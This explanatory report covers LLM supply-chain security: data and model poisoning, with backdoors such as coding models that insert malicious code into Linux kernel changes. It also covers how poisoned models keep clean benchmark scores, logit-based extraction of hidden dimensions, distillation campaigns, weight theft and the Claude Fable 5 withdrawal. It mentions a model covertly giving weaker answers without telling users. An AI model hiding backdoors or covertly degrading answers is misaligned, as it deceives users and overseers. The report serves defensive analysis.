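Clean models make mistakes too, so the increase matters more than the total. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 percent at this dose. A doctor trying out the model could easily miss an effect this modest. If 7 percent of answers are false, someone who reads ten has an almost even chance of seeing no false ones.

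The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks that the team used. This is surprising, since the tests covered medicine and the damage had spread beyond the targeted topics. The format of the tests may explain this, since medical benchmarks mostly require a model to choose from a short list of answers, whereas the harm appeared in text that the model wrote freely. A model may pick the right drug from a list but still recommend the wrong one in its own writing.

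TechSpot adds that prompt engineering and instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions) did not undo the damage. A product maker therefore can't count on its own system prompt or fine-tuning to repair a poisoned model.

Some accounts make the study sound more alarming than it was. NYU Langone, the hospital where the senior researcher works, says the team injected misinformation into popular models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". But only OpenAI can train GPT-4 from scratch, and TechSpot's fuller account mentions LLaMA 2 only in a cost estimate. The researchers calculated that attacking the 70-billion-weight version, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

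That estimate works out at 500 tokens per article and assumes that the attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the text, which the later experiment with 250 documents puts in doubt, at least for gibberish. It covers only writing the articles, not getting them into the training data. The team altered its own copy of the Pile instead of planting articles on the open web, but it did show that someone could hide fake articles in invisible code on a website, where a program collecting training text might pick them up. One example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

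### Changing a finished model

Someone who has a model's weights can skip pretraining and alter the model directly. Fendley and colleagues call it *model poisoning* when the attacker controls the training process and gives the victim a finished model.

In an early demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security edited a single fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The model's score on a standard test barely changed. The company then uploaded it to Hugging Face in 2023 under a name one letter different from the real developer's. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues used the same general idea to insert false medical facts into a model.

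In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model to make a harmless change, swapping one JavaScript coding convention for another. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the model made the swap even when she told it not to. She then fine-tuned it to write insecure code. After ten poisoned examples, it reliably produced code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

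Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones in one experiment. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites earlier work with a similar result, in which a model with 72 billion weights learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. So a product maker can't assume a bigger model will resist tampering better.

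Digital Trends and Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара* both take the story from The Register, so their agreement on the cost and time is not independent confirmation. Neither gives benchmark scores for the altered model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that tampering is cheap, but it shows little about whether a test would catch it.

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes an experiment in which a researcher at AISLE, a security company, altered several coding models to insert malicious code when a user asked for changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. All of the models' outputs on kernel tasks contained the malicious code, but the models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. The researcher worked alone, and altering each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on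 a single graphics processor.

Users supply the trigger here just by doing their jobs. A company that builds a coding assistant for web designers could use such a model for years without harm, but a company whose customers maintain Linux would have problems on the first day. A benchmark score that is accurate for the first company would be dangerously misleading for the second.

### Why an average hides a narrow change

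Suppose a product maker tests a model with 1,000 questions, two of which concern the poisoned subject. A clean model answers 800 correctly, including those two, and scores 80.0 percent. The poisoned model answers the other 998 questions the same way, so even though it gets both questions on the poisoned subject wrong, its score falls by only 0.2 percentage points, to 79.8 percent.

In general, the change in the score is

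Δ = *f* × *d*

where *f* is the share of questions on the poisoned subject and *d* is the drop in accuracy on that subject. Here *f* is 0.002 and *d* is 1, the largest drop possible. The test's own margin of error is much bigger than the result. If someone drew another 1,000 questions of the same kind, the clean model's score would typically move by about 1.3 points through chance alone.

A test may not include any questions on a narrower subject. If one question in 10,000 concerns it, about 90 percent of 1,000-question tests will contain none, and the poisoned model will score the same as the clean one on those tests.

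Fendley and colleagues list "clean performance" among the standard measures of a poisoning attack, meaning that the poisoned model should match the original on ordinary inputs to avoid suspicion. Because most benchmarks are public, an attacker can run them before releasing the model and discard any version that scores badly, so that good scores help hide the poisoning.

Public benchmarks can also be misleading when nobody has tampered with the model. Chen and colleagues review evidence that test questions often end up in training data, so a model may have been trained on the answers. They cite research in which models performed differently depending on when the test data was created. A model that has memorised the test questions about a drug may answer them correctly but still be unreliable when a patient asks about the drug in other words.

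Benchmarks are a sensible way to find out whether a model is broadly competent, and they would probably expose crude poisoning that damaged all its abilities. But they are a poor way to find a fault that affects only a small part of what the model does.

### Errors and biases that nobody planted

In the experiments above, the researchers knew the cause because they had done the tampering themselves. A product maker that finds a strange pattern in a model's answers usually can't be certain of the cause, which may be innocent.

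Chen and colleagues cite a measurement in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on medical questions fell by about 18 percent when the questions were not in English. Nobody suspected sabotage. They attribute the drop to unbalanced training data, which for many models is mostly English. If 5 percent of a test's questions were in other languages, an 18 percent drop on those questions would lower the overall result by less than 1 percent, but a clinic with mainly Spanish-speaking patients would get the full drop.

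Bias in tone or emphasis can be harder to measure than factual error. An attacker can poison every example on a broad theme, such as political issues, and the model may then slant its answers without stating anything false. If a model gives accurate facts about two competing drugs but always describes one more warmly, a benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong can't detect the bias.

Misinformation can also get into a model by accident. TechSpot reports that Alber and colleagues were worried about this "incidental" poisoning because the internet is already full of false medical claims. Even PubMed, a curated database of medical research, contains treatments that doctors have since abandoned. Outdated advice can harm a patient even if nobody intended it to, so it makes sense for a product maker to look for bad answers whatever their cause.

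The right repair depends on the cause. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that health systems may mistake a defect introduced in training for an attack on the running product. Staff might then spend weeks tightening input filters while the defect remains in the weights.

### Checking where a model came from

The easiest way to check a downloaded model is to compare its *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from the whole file, with the one the provider published. Changing even one weight gives a different hash. A *digital signature* also proves that the hash came from whoever holds the provider's secret key, so an attacker who replaces the file can't simply replace the hash too.

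flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply from a security blog, argues that these tools solved the problem of altered copies years ago. A malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, and a company that accepts only the original release never runs it. This seems right for cases like PoisonGPT, where the danger was that someone would download the wrong model.

A signature shows who published a model file, not whether the model is safe. If the provider unknowingly trained on poisoned text, it will sign the poisoned model and every signature check will pass. Signatures also don't settle whether a product maker should trust a version that a stranger has fine-tuned for, say, legal work, since the stranger's signature may be valid. A company that rents its model through an API has no file to check, and flyingpenguin points out that the provider can change the weights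 without customers being able to see it.

Semgrep's researchers and flyingpenguin disagree about how much it helps to have a model's weights. According to Dir.bg, Semgrep's researchers say that public weights give people almost no ability to predict what a model will do, whereas engineers can take ordinary software apart to see how it works. flyingpenguin replies that every known method of detecting a poisoned model requires some kind of access to it. For example, an auditor can compare the weights with those of the original, or look for signs of a backdoor in the model's internal calculations. Anthropic used the second method on models it had backdoored itself, and the method scored above 99 percent at telling bad behaviour from good, where guessing would score 50 percent.

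Having the weights makes an audit possible, but a product maker usually does not know what kind of behaviour to look for, as Anthropic did. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports several signs of backdoors in open-weight models and presents them as a basis for a practical scanner. Even a good backdoor scanner may miss false medical beliefs, because they have no trigger.

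The most thorough check would be to retrain the model on verified data and compare the results. This is possible only if the provider publishes the training data as well as the weights, which most providers of open-weight models don't do, and few product makers could afford the retraining.

### Testing and screening in the product's own field

Paxton-Fear argues that trusting an open-weight model will probably take more than performance tests and promises. A product maker can at least write its own test on the subjects its users ask about, which raises *f* in the formula. If all 1,000 questions concern medicines that a clinic prescribes, a large drop in accuracy on those medicines will show in the overall score. The questions should stay private so that an attacker can't train the model to answer them correctly. They should also ask for written answers like those the product will give.

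Detecting small effects still takes many questions. Suppose a clean model gets 10 percent of such answers wrong and a poisoned one gets 15 percent wrong. With 100 questions, the expected gap is five answers, and chance often produces a gap that large. With 1,000 questions, the gap would be about 50 and hard to attribute to chance, but someone with medical training would have to read 2,000 answers from the two models. The test also covers only subjects that its writers thought of. A general coding company would have had little reason to include the Linux kernel.

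The last option is to check each answer before the user sees it. Alber and colleagues built a program that picks out medical terms in a model's answer and compares the claims with a *knowledge graph*, a database of verified relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The program works with any model, runs on consumer hardware and caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content in their test. This is the most promising defence for a company that rents its model, because it needs no access to the weights or training data.

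The program also raises false alarms. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives its precision, the share of flagged content that really was harmful, as 81.3 percent. (The combined score in the same article implies 80.3.) So about one flag in five was wrong, and the proportion would be much higher in a product where harmful answers are rare. If half the content in the test was harmful, the program wrongly flagged about 22 percent of the harmless half. At the same rates, in a product that gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, the program would catch 92 of the harmful answers and flag about 2,200 harmless ones. A hospital would need staff to review the flagged answers, or would have to accept that its assistant often withholds correct advice.

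A knowledge graph also can't check what it doesn't contain. It may lack a new drug or still list an abandoned treatment, and it will probably fail to flag an answer that is accurate but leaves out a dangerous side effect. Coding tools can use security scanners in a similar way, with similar gaps. A scanner may detect a common flaw like those Paxton-Fear's model wrote, but it is less likely to detect code that runs safely and does the wrong thing.

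## Copying a model through its public interface

A company that rents out a model keeps the weights and sends customers only the output, but the output can reveal some of the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of weights from each of two OpenAI models for less than $20 in total. They had OpenAI's permission but used only API requests that any paying customer could send.

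OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs, so the attack is now mainly of historical interest. It still helps explain how a model's outputs can reveal its weights, and what customers lose when a provider prevents this. By 2026, providers were much more worried about distillation, which copies a model's abilities without revealing its weights.

### How the scores reveal a hidden number

A language model passes text through many layers of calculation. The last layer takes a list of numbers that sums up the text so far and turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

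**z** = *W***h**

Here **h** is the list of numbers, *W* is the table of weights in the last layer, and **z** is the list of scores. A token with a higher score gets a higher probability. The length of **h** is called the *hidden dimension*, and providers often keep it secret because it gives some indication of the model's overall size. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so **z** has about 100,000 entries. The hidden dimension of a large model is usually only a few thousand.

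Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and a hidden dimension of two. An attacker sends it three prompts, A, B and C, for which **h** is (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3). The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table.

| Word | Weights in *W* (secret) | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| coffee | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| milk | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
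| bread | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| soup | −1, 1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

For every word, the score for C is twice the score for A minus the score for B. For bread, for example, 2 × 0 − 5 = −5. A fourth prompt would also produce a mixture of columns A and B, because every column comes from only two hidden numbers. The columns have five entries each, but they all lie on one plane, so the attacker can tell that the hidden dimension is two without seeing *W* or **h**.

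Lists of 100,000 numbers are too long for anyone to spot such a pattern by eye, so the attacker puts them side by side and calculates their *singular values*, which measure how far the lists spread out in each independent direction. For the three columns above, the singular values are √80 (about 8.9), √45 (about 6.7) and 0. Two are above zero, so the hidden dimension is two.

The attacker needs more prompts than the model has hidden dimensions. With only prompts A and B, both singular values would be above zero, and there could still be a third direction that neither prompt had revealed. In a real model, rounding errors also turn the zeros into very small numbers, so the researchers looked for a sudden drop in the singular values. They tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. The number of large singular values grew with every new prompt until it reached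 2,048, then stopped growing.

The same lists also reveal most of the information about *W*. Columns A and B together equal *W* multiplied by a small two-by-two table *G* that the attacker doesn't know. The attacker can't work out *G* because the original weights and the substitute produce exactly the same scores, since (*WG*)(*G*<sup>−1</sup>**h**) = *W***h**. The attacker therefore learns which plane the scores lie on, but not the coordinates the model uses on that plane.

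### What OpenAI's models gave away

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of token scores. OpenAI's API did show the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Both features were useful to customers, but together they allowed the researchers to push any token into the top five, read its value and subtract the adjustment. The researchers rebuilt the full list by repeating this across the vocabulary.

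| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct, but asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. However, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found the same weakness, and their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, included an estimate for a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 lists from that model and saw the singular values drop at around 4,600. Their best guess was a hidden dimension of 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and faulty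 lists would make the count too high. This guess is reasonable but not certain, because the hidden dimension of babbage-002 is not a power of two.

The rest of each model stayed hidden. In the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, the last layer has about 131 million (32,000 × 4,096) of the model's 7 billion weights, or 2 percent. In the 65-billion-weight version, the share is 0.4 percent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers underneath, where the calculations are not simple multiplications, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. The result mattered mainly because nobody had previously extracted precise information of this kind from a commercial language model.

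OpenAI and Google responded with changes that blocked the attack or made it more expensive. Neither research team describes OpenAI's change exactly, but Carlini and colleagues had suggested, among other things, that providers stop customers from adjusting scores and viewing probabilities in the same request. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the remaining methods being too slow to be worth using. The best method that works without probabilities needs 3.7 requests per score, while the earlier attack needed a quarter of a request, so the change would have made an attack about 15 times slower, which would discourage a hobbyist more than a rich competitor.

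A provider could stop every known version of the attack by no longer letting customers adjust scores. But customers use this feature to ban unwanted words or to keep an answer in a fixed format. Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should consider leaving the leak open, because customers can use it to detect changes to a model. Customers otherwise have no good way to do so. Each model's scores lie in their own space, which identifies the model. If the scores change but the space doesn't, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the space changes, the provider has probably retrained the model more thoroughly or replaced it.

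### Learning from the answers

Distillation trains one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. A developer sends the teacher many tasks, keeps the good answers and fine-tunes the student to predict them token by token. The student can differ from the teacher in design and size. Hiding the teacher's token scores does not prevent distillation, because the student learns from the text of the answers.

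Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is especially valuable to someone copying the model. A student model trained only on final answers learns little about how to solve other problems, whereas the full reasoning gives it every step to imitate, so providers often hide the reasoning or show only a summary. The person copying the model can also have the original model grade the student's own attempts and use the grades in further training.

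Distillation is a standard method that providers use, without objection, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when someone does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without authorisation.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers bought access from resellers that spread requests across large networks of accounts, so that when Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign by MiniMax, one of the three developers, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

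The company named seven developers in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and gave much larger numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
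| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Copying didn't necessarily grow that much, because the periods differ and Anthropic had improved its detection. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a student model learned, because some of the developers used Claude for other work too, such as cleaning data and building their training software. But Anthropic says its own research achieved significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

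Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude, showed the users Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company sent internal code and working passwords to an American company while believing they were using Moonshot's Kimi. If the account is right, these users were mistaken about which model was at the core of the product they had chosen and who could read their data.

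On 8 September, the US government also accused Chinese companies of distillation, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and said they had copied from GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out what the company spent on acquiring data this way.

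### The dispute over the evidence

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, accused the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, quoted in AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance".

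The ministry also said that American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) gives one example, citing a South China Morning Post story that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. But the ministry's comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ministry also says that China's open-source models are open to American companies. The American companies object to fake accounts and broken terms of use, neither of which is needed to use a model that its developer gives away.

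Other critics object that the companies complaining have themselves been accused of using other people's work without permission. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faced 12 copyright cases in New York. The magazine asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own, and none had replied by publication.

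The criticism is fair and weakens the companies' moral case, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place. Anthropic has argued in court filings and submissions that training on books is lawful partly because it doesn't stop anyone from selling them. A distilled model does compete directly with the model it was trained to copy, though many authors would answer that chatbots compete with them too.

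Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's figures, which come from its private records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, as a competitor and as an open supporter of restrictions on chip exports to China. It says it identified the developers with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. But it also says the resellers mix traffic from different customers. Some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so dividing the total between developers must involve some judgement.

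SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank that wants to protect the US lead, says such counts are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified. It adds that Chinese models' rapid progress on benchmarks can't settle the question, because benchmark scores don't distinguish original engineering from copying.

The advisory adds less to the case than the signatures of three agencies might suggest. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory provided no evidence. Some of the advisory's details are also odd. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b,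 which OpenAI lets anyone download. They also say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt by Zhipu. These may be mistakes in summarising good intelligence, but outsiders can't tell.

The best independent evidence comes from Reuters, whose reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that training on American models' output had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use, with official encouragement (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times).

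*China copiază și la AI* (Moise, 2026) gives examples from the same review. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and built a set of 10,750 examples to fine-tune one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

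Chinese developers, including Alibaba, have distilled American models and published papers about it. But those projects were done openly and used thousands of examples. The claims about fraudulent accounts and roughly 190 million exchanges still come only from Anthropic and the US government. I expect the general account to prove more reliable than the individual numbers, because the developers' own papers support much of it.

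### What a copy does to the original and its users

The most visible effect of copying a model is a cheaper rival. The Straits Times reports in *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* that many companies prefer Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones. A cheaper rival hurts the original model's provider but may save product makers money.

Nobody knows how much of the rivals' quality comes from copying. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and still requires a lot of computing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models, which were three to six months behind in September 2026, may now fall up to nine months behind. Tighter defences against distillation are one suggested cause, but the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips at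 about the same time, so the wider gap is weak evidence that the defences worked.

A copy may also lack the original's safeguards. Some of these are filters that the provider runs outside the model, and a copy can't learn a filter from the answers that pass through it. A copy could learn the model's own refusals, but a developer who collects millions of answers about coding will collect few examples of them. Anthropic says its own research found that distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects.

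However, the student's developer can add its own safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 did badly in CAISI's jailbreak test, which is consistent with Anthropic's warning. But GLM-5.2, which withstood every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried, comes from Z.ai, another company accused of distillation. This result doesn't refute the warning, because a model that resists hijacking may still help a user build a weapon. It suggests that a product maker should test the particular model rather than infer its security from how the developer obtained the training data.

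The third danger is that attackers can practice on a copy. A provider may notice someone who sends thousands of strange prompts to its API, but it can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. An attacker could develop prompt injections or jailbreaks on the copy and send only the successful ones to the original.

Practising attacks on a student model works only if attacks *transfer*, meaning that an attack written for one model also works on another. In the hijacking contest that CAISI described, attacks rarely transferred from weaker models to more robust ones, so a student that is easier to attack than its teacher would be a poor place to practise. However, the contest did not specifically test students against their teachers, and a student may share more of its teacher's weaknesses than an unrelated model would.

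An attacker could succeed even if few of the attacks that work on the copy also work on the original. If the attacker finds 200 attacks that work on the copy, and 2 percent of them transfer, about four will succeed. A subscriber to a product like Copilot can already practise on the original, but risks being noticed, while a copy allows unlimited attempts in secret.

### Stealing the weights themselves

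Someone who steals a model's weights gets the complete model, unlike someone who distills it, though American officials often call distillation theft too. The thief copies the file of weights from the provider's computers, perhaps with an insider's help. A model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, takes up about 175 gigabytes if each weight is stored in 8 bits, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

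Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, including any the provider has not released, without a training run. The stolen model still contains its refusal training, but the thief can weaken that with a little fine-tuning, and the copy doesn't include the provider's external filters. Attacks developed on the stolen model should work just as well on the original as long as the provider keeps using the same weights. The provider can't recall or correct the stolen file.

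The 2024 extraction recovered weights, but only from one layer. The campaigns that Anthropic described collected answers and reasoning, and the developers behind them still had to train their own models. A locked-down data centre can help protect the weights file, but it doesn't stop a customer from saving the answers. Limiting accounts and showing only summaries of the reasoning are meant to make that kind of copying harder, and they don't protect the file from an employee who has access to it.

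### What honest customers pay

Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training a student model, but also for a product maker trying to find out why its assistant deleted the wrong file. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the system prompt, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. Copiers use such changes to expose the reasoning, but an honest developer might want to remove old messages to save money, or add a tool halfway through a task.

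Anthropic may also ask users to prove their identity if their accounts show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. This is a modest burden for an established company but a bigger one for someone with good reasons to stay anonymous. Safeguards against dangerous requests also have drawbacks, which are discussed in the case of Claude Fable 5.

Honest customers can also look like copiers. Anthropic's warning signs include a huge volume of repetitive requests on a narrow task. The three agencies also list new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. An insurer that launches a tool to sort claims could show all of these signs on its first day.

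If the insurer is banned by mistake, it can at least see the ban and complain. The agencies' second recommendation is more troubling. They advise providers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers to make them less useful as training data, which amounts to data poisoning by the provider. If the provider suspects the wrong customer, people who rely on that customer's product get worse answers, and nobody tells them. A provider that handles 10 million honest requests a day and wrongly suspects one in a thousand would send out 10,000 altered answers a day. For a tool that gives medical or legal advice, refusing the request would be much safer.

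These measures do make copying harder. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cyber skills because of the model's stronger safeguards. But Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they considered less well protected. Developers can also buy records of conversations that legitimate users have had with Claude through other companies' apps, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. A provider can't stop that by checking its customers' identities, because the people who asked the questions were real customers.

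## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off for every customer three days later, although nobody had attacked a customer's product. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic said it could comply only by withdrawing the model.

Anthropic offered the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

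Fable's safeguards had annoyed customers before the government got involved. They sent requests on subjects such as cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. But *Grounded*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that Fable also gave deliberately weaker answers, without telling users, to requests that seemed to involve building or copying a leading AI model. Developers objected within hours. Within two days, Anthropic apologised, called the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered instead. In September, three US agencies nevertheless recommended similar covert changes against suspected copiers.

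### From the order to the return

According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1pm Washington time on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule also applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access that evening.

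On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day with a new safeguard.

Published accounts give four different lengths for the withdrawal. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds down to two weeks, while *Fable’s Return and Fallout* rounds up to three. Agentpedia (2026) counts about 18 days and McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19. The controls ended 18 days after 12 June, and the model returned after 19. The start date also depends on the time zone, because access ended late in the evening in Washington, when it was already 13 June in Europe and Asia.

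The actual gap in access was close to 18 days for at least one route. A programmer's log shows access ending at 9:59pm Washington time on 12 June. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's models, records a successful request about 18 days and five hours later.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's letter cited an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Freifeld of Reuters, who reported on a copy of it. Bloomberg's report on the same letter, carried by News Times (2026), says Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two reports are compatible, since Lutnick could name a danger without explaining why these models posed it.

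Officials also commented outside the letter. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said the government had told Anthropic about a jailbreak and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Sacks said the government would lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem. A senior White House official, quoted by IAPP, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

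However, an official in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which could take a few weeks. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds a third concern, that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which group or how. A better safeguard on Fable would address Sacks's complaint but not the other two concerns.

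In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the demonstration it had reviewed identified only a few minor software flaws, all previously known. It said that before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic suspected that no provider can prevent every narrow jailbreak. It therefore argued that finding one should not lead to the recall of "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

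Anthropic later published test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). According to this account, Fable had found several vulnerabilities during Amazon's tests and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are correct, attackers without access to Fable could still use other models to do what Amazon's tests had revealed.

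This is a strong argument, but it relies on Anthropic's own tests and covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. The government may have worried about what else the technique could unlock, but it has not published evidence that the technique unlocked anything more.

Outside lawyers mostly criticised the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In January the House of Representatives had thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. He also calls the letter "standardless" and based on contested facts. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls it odd that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users. The R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that the government placed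 no similar controls on GPT-5.5. That inconsistency is hard to defend if the jailbreak was the only reason for the order, but it matters less if officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos.

None of these critics tested the safeguards, but CAISI did. According to Anthropic, whose account of the results is the only public one, CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That finding about the old safeguards would be awkward for the government, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

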